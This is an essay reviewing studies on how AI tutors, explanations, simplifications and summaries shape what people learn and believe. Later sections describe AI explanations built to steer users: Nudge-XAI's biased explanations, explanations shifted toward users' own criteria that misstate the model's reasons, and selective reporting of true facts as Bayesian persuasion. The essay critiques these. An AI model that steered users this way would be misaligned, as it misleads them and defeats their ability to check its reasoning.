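Four of the six experiments favored guidance, but only those in the top two rows changed how the AI responded, and their results conflict. In the programming experiment, students with either AI did better on the exercise than students without one, but learned no more from it. The other four experiments changed what the learners did, which has more to do with study habits than with how an AI frames its answers.

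The largest gain, 0.78 SD, also came from a small sample, the 95 students in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026). The students first studied construction-engineering slides, and then kept reviewing them, asked an AI whatever they liked, or followed a five-step framework for talking to the same AI. An effect of that size would be remarkable in ordinary schooling, and a larger trial would probably find a smaller one.

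### When an explanation is enough

Contractor and Reyes also ran an experiment in which ChatGPT, with no tutoring instructions, helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had had access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

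Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. One asked about the main technical challenges of CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and got a list of four, each briefly explained. The student then asked which to address first and how scientists might overcome it. ChatGPT answered directly every time, but the student decided what to ask and still had to write an essay.

A small group of students had ChatGPT write their essay. Graders rated those essays 1.5 standard deviations higher than the ones written without AI, but the advantage was gone when the same students wrote unaided a week later. These students chose how to use the AI, which weakens the comparison in the same way as the one between hints and answers in the fraction experiment.

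Still, the results suggest that whether the AI asks or tells may matter less than whether it does the part of the task that the person needs to practice. A student who is given an explanation of gene editing still has plenty to do, but one who is given the solution to a fraction problem has nothing left to work out. In the news study, people needed to practice deciding whether a story was real, and the chatbot was set up to persuade them of the answer. Contrastive explanations, which explain why one answer holds rather than another that the listener had in mind, have also improved people's later decisions without AI.

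### What study modes have shown so far

Chatbot companies now offer question-led versions of their products. OpenAI introduced study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of guiding questions that suit the student's goal and skill level. The feature began as a set of written instructions to the model. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI accepted that this approach would cause some inconsistent behavior and mistakes because it let the company learn quickly from students' feedback.

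OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some used one of two versions of study mode, and the others used resources such as Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

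No group in that study used ChatGPT in its ordinary mode, so the gain in microeconomics might have come from the guiding questions or from having any chatbot available to explain the material, as it apparently did for the undergraduates who studied gene editing. OpenAI is now testing its methods for measuring learning over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students. A longer study would help to show whether gains last, but it would also need a group using ordinary ChatGPT to show whether the questions matter.

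Contractor and Reyes summarize a larger trial of Guided Learning, a similar feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, some classes used the feature in half of their weekly lessons and the others continued as usual. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test taken without AI. This is good evidence that the feature can improve on ordinary lessons, but the trial did not compare it with a chatbot that gives answers.

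Two comparisons with human teaching give reason to think that AI can teach well, but they also don't separate the effect of asking questions from the rest of what a good tutor does. In *StudentBench* (2026), which analyzed 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

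Questions can also help a tutor find out what a student is thinking. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in a British trial checked messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, before students saw them. One tutor said the drafts led her to ask students why they had chosen an answer, whereas before she had mainly tried to work out their misconception herself. A student's reply might show that the tutor's guess was wrong, which she would not learn by simply explaining the supposed mistake.

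*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a system that teaches people about logical fallacies. LFTutor is the closest equivalent to a study mode for judging arguments. In one example, a student thinks a political candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for examples of the friend's actions harming the candidate's performance. If the student gives a complete but still flawed argument, LFTutor switches from asking questions to refuting the argument.

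In a study by Shi and colleagues, 20 people tried LFTutor and rated it higher than ordinary language models. The ratings show that people thought it taught well, but that kind of evidence proved unreliable in the news study. A test of skill would give learners new arguments to judge on their own, perhaps a week later. Some of those arguments would have to be valid, because LFTutor's lessons are built around flawed ones.

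## Fitting an answer to the listener

Suppose a chatbot recommends surgery to a lung cancer patient, and she asks why. The recommendation stays the same, but a useful explanation depends on the alternative she had in mind. If she expected radiation therapy, the answer compares the outcomes of the two treatments after five years. If she hoped to avoid treatment, it describes how the cancer would progress if untreated.

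To choose between these answers, the chatbot has to guess what is on her mind. The same guess could help it pick the reason she would accept most readily, even if that reason played no part in the recommendation. Fitting an answer to the listener can therefore make it clearer, more persuasive, or both.

### The question behind "why"

People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology and concluded that "why P?" generally means "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. A contrastive explanation cites the difference between the two.

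One of his examples is the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed. It is a poor answer for someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot was a reason to do that too.

Contrastive explanations can also be short. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and the user expected a spider, the program can point to the animal's six legs. Having six legs doesn't prove that the animal is a beetle, but it rules out a spider, which answers the user's question. A complete explanation would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and every other feature that makes an animal a beetle.

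Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think the theory goes too far. They argue that people sometimes ask why out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and want to hear how one event led to another. A child who asks why the sky is blue, for example, probably isn't comparing blue with another color. People rarely say which kind of question they are asking or what their foil is, so an AI system that guesses wrong will answer a different question from the one they meant.

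Miller also recognized that an explainer and a listener may want different things. He wrote that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely explanation that convinces people may be better when it leads them to act in some positive way. But the listener, who asked to understand the decision, would come away with a mistaken idea of it.

### Explaining only the difference

A system could find out a user's foil by asking for their own answer first, but people tend to dislike advice that arrives after they have decided. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tests predicting the foil instead. In the study's task, people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys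 indoor and group activities. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would choose resistance training.

The system gives each exercise a score, f = w · g(x, y). The list g(x, y) records how well exercise y suits person x on each point, such as intensity, flexibility or being indoors, and the weights w set how much each point counts. The researchers estimated one set of weights, w_expert, from an exercise scientist's rankings, and another, w_lay, from choices ordinary people made without help. When the AI is right, it suggests the exercise that scores highest under w_expert. The foil is the exercise that scores highest under w_lay, excluding the AI's suggestion.

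The system then compares the two exercises point by point, using the expert's weights:

Δ = w_expert ∘ g(x, fact) − w_expert ∘ g(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying each weight by the matching entry in the list. A positive entry in Δ favors the AI's suggestion, a negative entry favors the foil, and the explanation leaves out points where the two exercises tie. GPT-4 turned the remaining points into sentences. In Natalie's explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, her other goal. The ordinary, one-sided explanation lists everything in favor of pilates, including its gentle intensity and its usual group setting.

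Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults and kept 628 in the analysis. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on about 71% of the questions it helped with. The table shows scores adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| What participants saw | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
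|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People who had read contrasts with the predicted choice were eight percentage points more accurate when judging new cases on their own than people who had read one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). That is less than half a question on a five-question test. During practice, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%).

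The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded participants in the AI groups who scored below 20%, which probably made those groups look better. The exclusion matters less when comparing kinds of explanation, because the same rule applied to every AI group.

The study also leaves uncertain how much the prediction itself helped. Contrasts with a random exercise seemed to teach people less than contrasts with the predicted one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Even a random exercise often suited the fictional person in some way, so it gave participants something to think about. The interface also presented the random exercise as a choice "many people" would make, which the researchers had no reason to think was true. A better prediction might have taught people more, since the system used one model of the average person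 although the people whose choices trained it had disagreed a good deal.

The last column of the table, however, shows that contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without it. The way the researchers simulated mistakes may explain part of this. When the AI had to be wrong, it suggested the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared this with another wrong exercise, so participants could understand the comparison and still choose a wrong answer.

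Unlike in the earlier work on cognitive forcing, making people decide first did not reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining why the AI's choice was better than the person's own was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit. If so, the feature that helps people learn from a correct suggestion also helps persuade them to give up a correct answer. A fairer design might make a real case for the person's choice too. The researchers cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often when explanations gave reasons both for and against a claim.

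Participants' impressions were again a poor guide, since how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Contrasts with the predicted choice also worked better for participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. They got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The final test came straight after the practice, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would remember the lesson a week later.

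### Simpler words

A system can also adapt to how well a person reads. Medical writers take more than two and a half hours on average to write a plain-language summary of a study, according to figures in *ReLay* (2026), and language models can cut the drafting time by over 40%. The resulting summaries are usually easier to read.

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also understand more. Their experiment had 4,563 participants, about ten times as many as earlier experiments. The Google researchers used Gemini models to rewrite 31 short texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Participants read the original, the simplified version or both, and answered two questions about each text. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%.

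People who read the originals got 44.3% of the questions right, compared with 48.2% for those who read the simplified versions. Gains were small in most subjects, such as 3.5 points for law and 5.5 for finance. The exception was biomedical papers, with a gain of 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). Simplifying tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original could answer. When participants could no longer look back at the text, everyone did worse, but the overall gain was about the same.

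Simplification therefore improves tested comprehension, mostly where the original is very hard. It also raised confidence, and did so in more subjects than it raised accuracy. Some readers probably felt they understood a simplified text better when they did not.

The researchers wrote the questions from the originals without seeing the rewrites, which kept them from favoring the simplified texts. But with only two questions per text, a rewrite could drop a lot of content without lowering anyone's score.

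Google's system had a method for limiting such losses. During development, one model rated the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10. Another split the original into separate claims and checked whether each appeared in the new version. A missing claim or a lost nuance added two error points, a lost detail added one, and an untrue addition added four. The system divided the total by ten and subtracted the result from the readability rating. A rewrite that omitted four claims but gained one point in readability would therefore still have scored 0.2 higher overall. The researchers set these weights by their own judgment of each error's seriousness. Someone simplifying a lease or a medicine leaflet would have reason to set them differently.

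Missing information in a hospital discharge letter can do real harm. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* compared a conventional letter with one that GPT-4 wrote to be easy to read, testing readers on the diagnosis, treatment, investigations and follow-up instructions. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median score was 4 with the AI's letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students in Turin, the medians were 4 and 3. Participants received one letter or the other depending on whether their age was odd or even, which is not true randomization but seems unlikely to explain the gap in scores.

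The two papers above are unusual in testing what people understood. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, used ratings and readability scores as its main outcomes. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, simplified texts about treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence made people feel they understood more, and the paper calls for objective tests of knowledge.

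Simplification does not cause every gap in a simple text. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, specialists reviewed leaflets on eye diseases that chatbots had written from scratch at a seventh-grade reading level. The specialists most often noticed that long-term monitoring was missing. Yet the leaflets were about as complete as those written without a set reading level, so the chatbots may have failed to treat monitoring as important.

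A patient who reads such a leaflet cannot tell that anything is missing. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes trials in which a member of the research team guards against this by checking every AI summary for obvious errors and unsafe omissions before the patient sees it. The next section covers how omissions can steer people.

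### Changing the reasons themselves

Some researchers have deliberately used predictions about users to steer them. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, review their trials of Nudge-XAI, which predicts how showing or emphasizing an explanation would influence the user. It then biases its explanations to guide the user toward the AI's suggestion without coercion. This is meant to help people make better decisions, but it can only do so when the suggestion is better than what the user would have chosen alone. Users would struggle to check that if the system has selected the explanations for their effect.

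A system could go further and change the reasons it reports. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested what happens when an explanation moves step by step from the model's real reasons toward the user's own. The 167 participants first made decisions without AI, so the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to different criteria. In the main experiment, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The predictions were always the model's own. The researchers changed only which criteria the explanation highlighted, and participants did not know this.

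A number called α (alpha) controlled the mixture:

criteria shown = α × user's criteria + (1 − α) × model's criteria

The explanation gives the model's criteria when α is 0 and the user's when α is 1. Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and relies mostly on education, while the user would rely mostly on occupation. The invented weights below show how the explanation would change with α.

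| α | Education | Working hours | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the model's criteria) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 1 (the user's criteria) | 20% | 10% | 70% |

At 0.25, the explanation exaggerates the role of occupation but still puts education first. At 0.75, it presents occupation as the main reason for a prediction that hardly depended on it.

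Participants judged 50 cases, ten at each level of α. They agreed with the AI significantly more often at α values of 0.75 and above than when they saw its real criteria, both when predicting incomes and when predicting whether someone would want a second date. For dating, agreement also rose at 0.25, so a small adjustment may be enough when people have little besides personal taste to rely on.

The third task was to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The adjusted explanations did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, perhaps because participants saw more at stake and were more careful. But participants trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it, especially from 0.75 upward. A court official who comes to trust a system for reasons it never used might check its next prediction less carefully. Yang and colleagues see this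 as a risk of overreliance, though it had not yet appeared in participants' decisions.

The model's prediction was the same at every level of α. Adjusting the explanation made the model seem to reason as participants did, but gave them no better evidence that the prediction was correct. More agreement can still be an improvement if the model predicts better than people do. Yang and colleagues also report that differences between individuals mattered less when the explanations matched people's own criteria, so a skeptical temperament may offer little protection.

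The researchers then told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. When the task was predicting reoffending, 71.8% objected to the adjustment, 95.2% considered disclosure necessary, and 64.7% wanted disclosure to be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept the adjustment for dating. They expected disclosure in the other tasks too, even where they found the adjustment acceptable. Since none of them knew about the adjustment while they were deciding, the experiment could not show whether disclosure would have weakened its influence.

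In both the Pilates and income examples, the system guesses what the user thinks. The exercise system uses the guess to decide which of its reasons to mention. Every point in the explanation comes from the expert's weights, so a participant who learns it learns something about choosing exercises. The income system uses the guess to change the weights it reports, so a user trying to catch a mistake would look in the wrong place. They might carefully check a person's job title and miss an error in the education level, even though the prediction depended on education.

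This suggests testing an adapted explanation by asking whether a user who believed it could predict how the model would respond to a change in the facts. A selective but accurate explanation would let them do this, at least for the points it mentions. After a heavily adjusted one, they would wrongly expect a new job to change the income prediction and a new degree to make little difference.

The exercise system would sometimes fail this test too. When the researchers made the AI err, its suggestion came from the model of lay choices but its explanation still used the expert's weights, so participants read reasons that had played no part in the suggestion. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which argues that the decision is good. On those questions, participants got a justification of a bad decision and had no way of knowing it.

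### True of the model, misleading about the world

An accurate explanation of a model's behavior can still mislead people about the world. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an AI system to give another result. If a system rejects Tom's loan application, it might explain that it would have approved him if his salary had been at least £30,000. This answers the question most rejected applicants have and tells Tom what to do next. He can act on it because the system decides who gets the loan.

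Now suppose the system only predicts Tom's salary, and people with office plants happen to earn more. It could truthfully report that it would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned a plant. If Tom buys one, the prediction will rise without any change in his pay.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people confuse the two. They asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom who wanted to earn more. One group considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment, without hearing about any AI. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told this too and saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor. The researchers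 made up the explanations for the experiment.

Participants answered two questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. The question about correlation was whether they would expect people with, say, an office plant to have higher salaries. The question about cause was whether they would recommend that Tom buy a plant to try to raise his salary.

The counterfactual explanations made people significantly more willing to recommend action than the prediction alone (p < 0.001), but did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36). Participants therefore seem to have changed their minds about what causes a high salary without seeing any stronger connection between salary and the factors. The effect was small overall, and it was not significant for education or employment sector, which people already considered good ways to raise a salary. It came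 from factors such as plants and haircuts, where the explanation could mislead people more.

Tešić and Hahn then repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a note. Those who saw explanations read in the note that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations did not show what causes higher salaries. The explanations again made people more willing to recommend action when there was no note. People who also got the note were significantly less willing (p = 0.01), and answered about the same as people who had seen only the prediction.

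The correction worked, but it may not have removed every false impression. In this larger experiment, seeing only the prediction made people somewhat more willing to recommend action than people who had never heard of the AI (p = 0.02), and adding the note made no significant difference in this group. The conditions also favored the note, because participants saw it on a page of its own and again just before they answered, and some may have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted. A sentence in small print at the bottom of a chatbot's reply would probably have less effect.

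## How an answer made of true statements can steer

The counterfactual explanations that led people to recommend an office plant were true of the AI system. People drew a false conclusion because they inferred more than the explanations stated. Listeners often do this, and it usually serves them well, since speakers tend to have reasons for what they mention and how they phrase it. But it also lets a chatbot steer users without saying anything false.

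### What a choice of words gives away

If a surgeon tells a lung cancer patient that 10 in 100 people die after an operation, instead of saying that 90 survive, the patient may suspect, perhaps correctly, that 10 deaths is a lot. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that framing research had used an incomplete idea of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent when neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. If she can infer something relevant, the choice leaks information, and reacting to it can be reasonable.

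Let A and B be the two descriptions, and let C be a fact that matters to the listener, for example, that this operation is deadlier than most. Suppose speakers say A more often when C is true than when it is false (P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)). By Bayes' rule, C is then more probable after the listener hears A than after she hears B (P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")).

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment that tested whether speakers choose their words this way. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so the results often differed from what the sides suggested. When each color came up three times, 83% of the people whose die was mostly white said that black had come up three times out of six, compared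 with 36% of those whose die was mostly black. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they expected.

A listener who never saw the die could use this habit. If she considers both dice equally likely and hears "black, three out of six", the probability that the die was mostly white is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If she had heard the same result reported as "white, three out of six", the probability would have been 21%.

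Listeners seem to pick up such clues. In another of the experiments, participants had one full glass of water and one empty one. The researchers asked them to pour water from one to the other and then to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both glasses were now half full, but participants who were told to place a half-empty cup more often chose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterward showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

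A speaker's wording can reveal their opinion as well as their expectations. Other participants read about either a brilliant research team or an incompetent one, with identical success rates, and then described the team to a supervisor by giving either its success rate or its failure rate. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to give the success rate. Choosing the positive term can therefore work as an implicit recommendation.

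This makes the patients who reacted to surgical deaths in the McNeil experiment look more sensible. But physicians, who presumably had a better idea of how many people usually die after surgery, reacted just as strongly. They should have learned less from the wording, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Sher and McKenzie are also cautious about the disease problem, which offers a choice between a sure program and a gamble. In a preliminary experiment, they told people both outcomes of each program, asked which program they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording did leak a preference. But people tended to describe the gamble by both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do, so Sher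 and McKenzie concluded that they did not yet know how much leakage mattered in that problem.

If listeners are drawing inferences, those who are good at it should show larger framing effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested this with sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states that the groups are equal but treats boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a report on equal test scores that used either boys or girls as the standard, then chose which group was naturally better at math. They later took a separate test of how well they could infer a fictional journalist's beliefs from such sentences. Those who had chosen the group used as the standard averaged 80% on this test, compared with 70% for those who had chosen the other group.

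The difference is modest, and a correlation cannot show that skill at inference caused the framing effect. The correlation is still evidence against the idea that only careless readers respond to wording. Another explanation, which Leong (2017) contrasts with leakage, is that calling beef "lean" makes people think of favorable evidence before unfavorable evidence, and so come up with more favorable evidence. This effect would not depend on what the speaker knows. Both processes could occur in the same listener.

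People can also reject what they infer. Holmes and colleagues asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most, and 71% pointed to the statements of equality. Making boys the standard raised the share who considered boys better from 29% to 51% in this group, and from 35% to 77% among the other participants. When the researchers used groups with no stereotype about math, such as Montanans and Wyomingites, the effect was no longer weaker among people who pointed to the statements. Participants seem to have discounted the implication when they had a reason to object to it.

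### When nobody chose the words

The inference about the surgeon depends on her wording varying with the facts. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to give survival rates for every operation. The patient will read about survivors whether the operation is unusually safe or dangerous, so P("A" | C) equals P("A" | not C) and she learns nothing about the risk from the choice of wording. If that choice reassures her, she is making a mistake, even though the same inference would have been sound with the surgeon. Similarly, if a chatbot repeats the user's own terms, a patient who asks how many people die will get an answer in deaths, and the choice of wording will reflect only how she asked.

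*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) questions whether theories built for human conversation, in which speakers cooperate to be understood, fit language models. A model produces text by predicting the next word, and the paper cites experiments in which models did better on a task when the correct answer was itself a likely piece of text. A chatbot might therefore write "mortality rate" just because the phrase often follows "surgery".

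A model's choice between "survive" and "die" could convey information about an operation's risk. The people who wrote the training text chose their words for reasons, and if they wrote about mortality more often when it was high, the model may have learned to do the same. Researchers could check this without human participants by having a model describe many operations with known death rates and seeing whether it uses "die" more often when the rate is higher.

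People may already allow for some of this. Rao and Wu (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, recorded brain activity while participants read ironic remarks attributed either to a person or to an AI companion. Participants took the same remarks as irony significantly less often when they were attributed to the AI, and their brain responses were weaker. They seem to have treated the AI's words as less deliberate. This may be harder with "90% survive", because readers notice irony, but people in the water-glass experiment responded to the wording without knowing it.

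*On glasses half full or half empty* shifts the philosophical dispute over framing from whether people are rational to how they interpret what they hear. This fits the patient well, since she may be reasoning soundly but mistaking a chatbot's habit for a surgeon's judgment.

### Three facts out of ten

The choice of which facts to include can change people's beliefs more than the choice of wording. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a new drug prevents migraines, and starts with even odds (1 to 1) that it does. Of ten independent trials, six favor the drug and four do not. Each trial had a two-in-three chance of favoring the drug if it works and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't, so a favorable trial doubles the odds that it works and an unfavorable one halves them.

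| What the user learns | Change in the odds | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten trials | 2⁶ × (½)⁴ = 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three favorable trials, taken at face value | 2³ = 8 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three unfavorable trials, taken at face value | (½)³ = ⅛ | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Three favorable trials, knowing how the chatbot picks them | 0.997 ÷ 0.701 ≈ 1.42 | 1.42 to 1 | 59% |

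Using only true statements, the chatbot could leave this user almost convinced that the drug works or almost convinced that it doesn't. The last row applies if she knows that the chatbot reports three favorable trials whenever at least three of the ten are favorable. She should then ask how likely such a report would be if the drug worked and how likely it would be if it didn't.

If the drug works, the probability of at most two favorable trials is (1 + 20 + 180) / 3¹⁰. The three terms cover zero, one and two favorable trials, and the total is 201 / 59,049, or 0.3%. If the drug doesn't work, the probability is (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520) / 59,049, or 29.9%. So the chatbot could find three favorable trials 99.7% of the time for a drug that works, and 70.1% of the time for one that doesn't. Since it could usually report three favorable trials either way, its report should hardly change her confidence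 that the drug works.

In this case the trusting user, at 89%, ends up closer to the 80% that the full evidence supports than the wary user does, at 59%. But the trusting user would also be at 89% if only three of the ten trials had favored the drug, when the full evidence would support just 6%. The wary user avoids that error because she knows the rule, but she still doesn't know the results of the trials she wasn't shown. A better answer would be "six of the ten trials favored the drug", which is shorter than a description of three trials and would bring her to 80%.

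The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow studied this sort of steering in a formal model. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), they showed that a sender can influence even a perfectly rational listener who knows how the sender selects information. Their example is a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who designs the investigation and truthfully reports every result can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

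In such a model, the listener's beliefs must average out to her starting belief. The wary user will read about three favorable trials in 85% of cases, which raises her belief to 59%. In the other 15%, she infers from the missing report that at most two trials were favorable, and her belief drops to 1%. Weighted by how often they occur, these beliefs average 50%, which is where she started.

Her decisions need not balance in the same way. Suppose she will take the drug only if she is at least 55% sure that it works. She would take it 43% of the time if she always saw all ten trials, but under the chatbot's rule she takes it 85% of the time. When the drug is useless, she takes it 70% of the time instead of 8%, although she has never believed anything false about the odds.

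In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender chooses a rule in advance, and the listener knows what the rule is. A chatbot's instructions and training may amount to such a rule, but users can rarely see it, so many of them will be closer to the trusting user than to the wary one.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, considered a different case, in which the listener already has all the facts and the persuader offers a way to interpret them. The listener accepts the interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than her own does. Suppose the chatbot lists all ten migraine trials and adds that the four unfavorable ones came from the same laboratory, so they should count as one. The odds become 2⁶ × ½, or 32 to 1, and the probability rises from 80% to 97%. If it instead said this about the six favorable trials, the odds would be 2 × (½)⁴, or 1 to 8, and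 the probability would fall to 11%.

Both interpretations fit the results better than the assumption that the trials were independent, because trials that share a flaw are bound to agree. The observed pattern is about 22 times as probable under the first interpretation as under independence, and about 55 times as probable under the second. A good fit is therefore a poor reason to accept either. The user needs to know whether the trials in each group share a flaw. If they do, pointing it out helps the user.

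### What a summary changes

A summary has to leave things out, so its writer is in the same position as the chatbot with the ten trials. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often summarizing changes a text's tone. They had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral.

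The summaries changed the text's class (positive, neutral or negative) in 21.86% of cases on average. Complete reversals were rare. In the news interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries from three of the models and 21% from the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3. A shopper who read only those summaries would often have mistaken a customer's enthusiasm for mild approval.

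Some of these changes may come from the classifier, which could easily class a long, rambling interview differently from a tidy paragraph about it. The models were small or old, even in 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The measurement did not involve anyone reading the summaries, so it cannot show that the changes affected anybody's opinion.

Alessa and colleagues also compared the summaries with different parts of the source. In 5.94% of cases, a summary was clearly closer to the first third of the text than to the middle. In such a summary, a reviewer who starts with praise and ends with a complaint about the battery could seem satisfied. They tested one remedy, which was to summarize the beginning, middle and end separately and give each about a third of the space. This guards against ignoring the later parts, but equal space doesn't guarantee fair emphasis.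 If a review reports only in its last sentence that the battery caught fire, a good summary should probably begin with the fire.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment in which 278 American participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants saw each product's description first. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some of the reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it.

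Summaries moved opinions in the direction of their tone, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to the study's prediction. Order mattered most, with summaries having more influence when people read them first and reviews having about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

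The experiment went beyond framing, because the researchers created opposite versions of real summaries by reversing their claims. In the original camera summary the autofocus was fast, and in the negative version it was slow, so readers were responding to different claims about the camera rather than to a choice of emphasis. The result on order is still relevant to accurate summaries. A shopping site that places the summary above the reviews puts it where it has most influence, and the reviews can correct a first impression only if the shopper reads them. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed.

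They also cite a study by Govers and colleagues, in which readers of AI summaries of social media discussions wrongly believed that polarized discussions were balanced. Showing what percentage of commenters agreed caused another problem, because it made readers conform more to the majority. A count is the right correction for the migraine trials because each trial is separate evidence about the drug, but forty people who agree in a comment thread may all be repeating the same thing.

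### Tone of voice and the name on the label

A chatbot can also make facts sound more or less impressive without changing them. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built FrameRef, a large collection of such rewordings. A language model restated short factual claims in five styles, appealing to authority, consensus, emotion, sensation or prestige. For example, the consensus version described the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan's birth in Dallas as "widely acknowledged". A second model checked that each version kept the main claim.

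The researchers tested all six versions of 40 claims, half of them false, on 120 participants. Each participant judged 20 claims without looking anything up, for a total of 2,400 judgments. Framing had a statistically significant effect on how often participants accepted false claims (p = 0.038), but not on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23).

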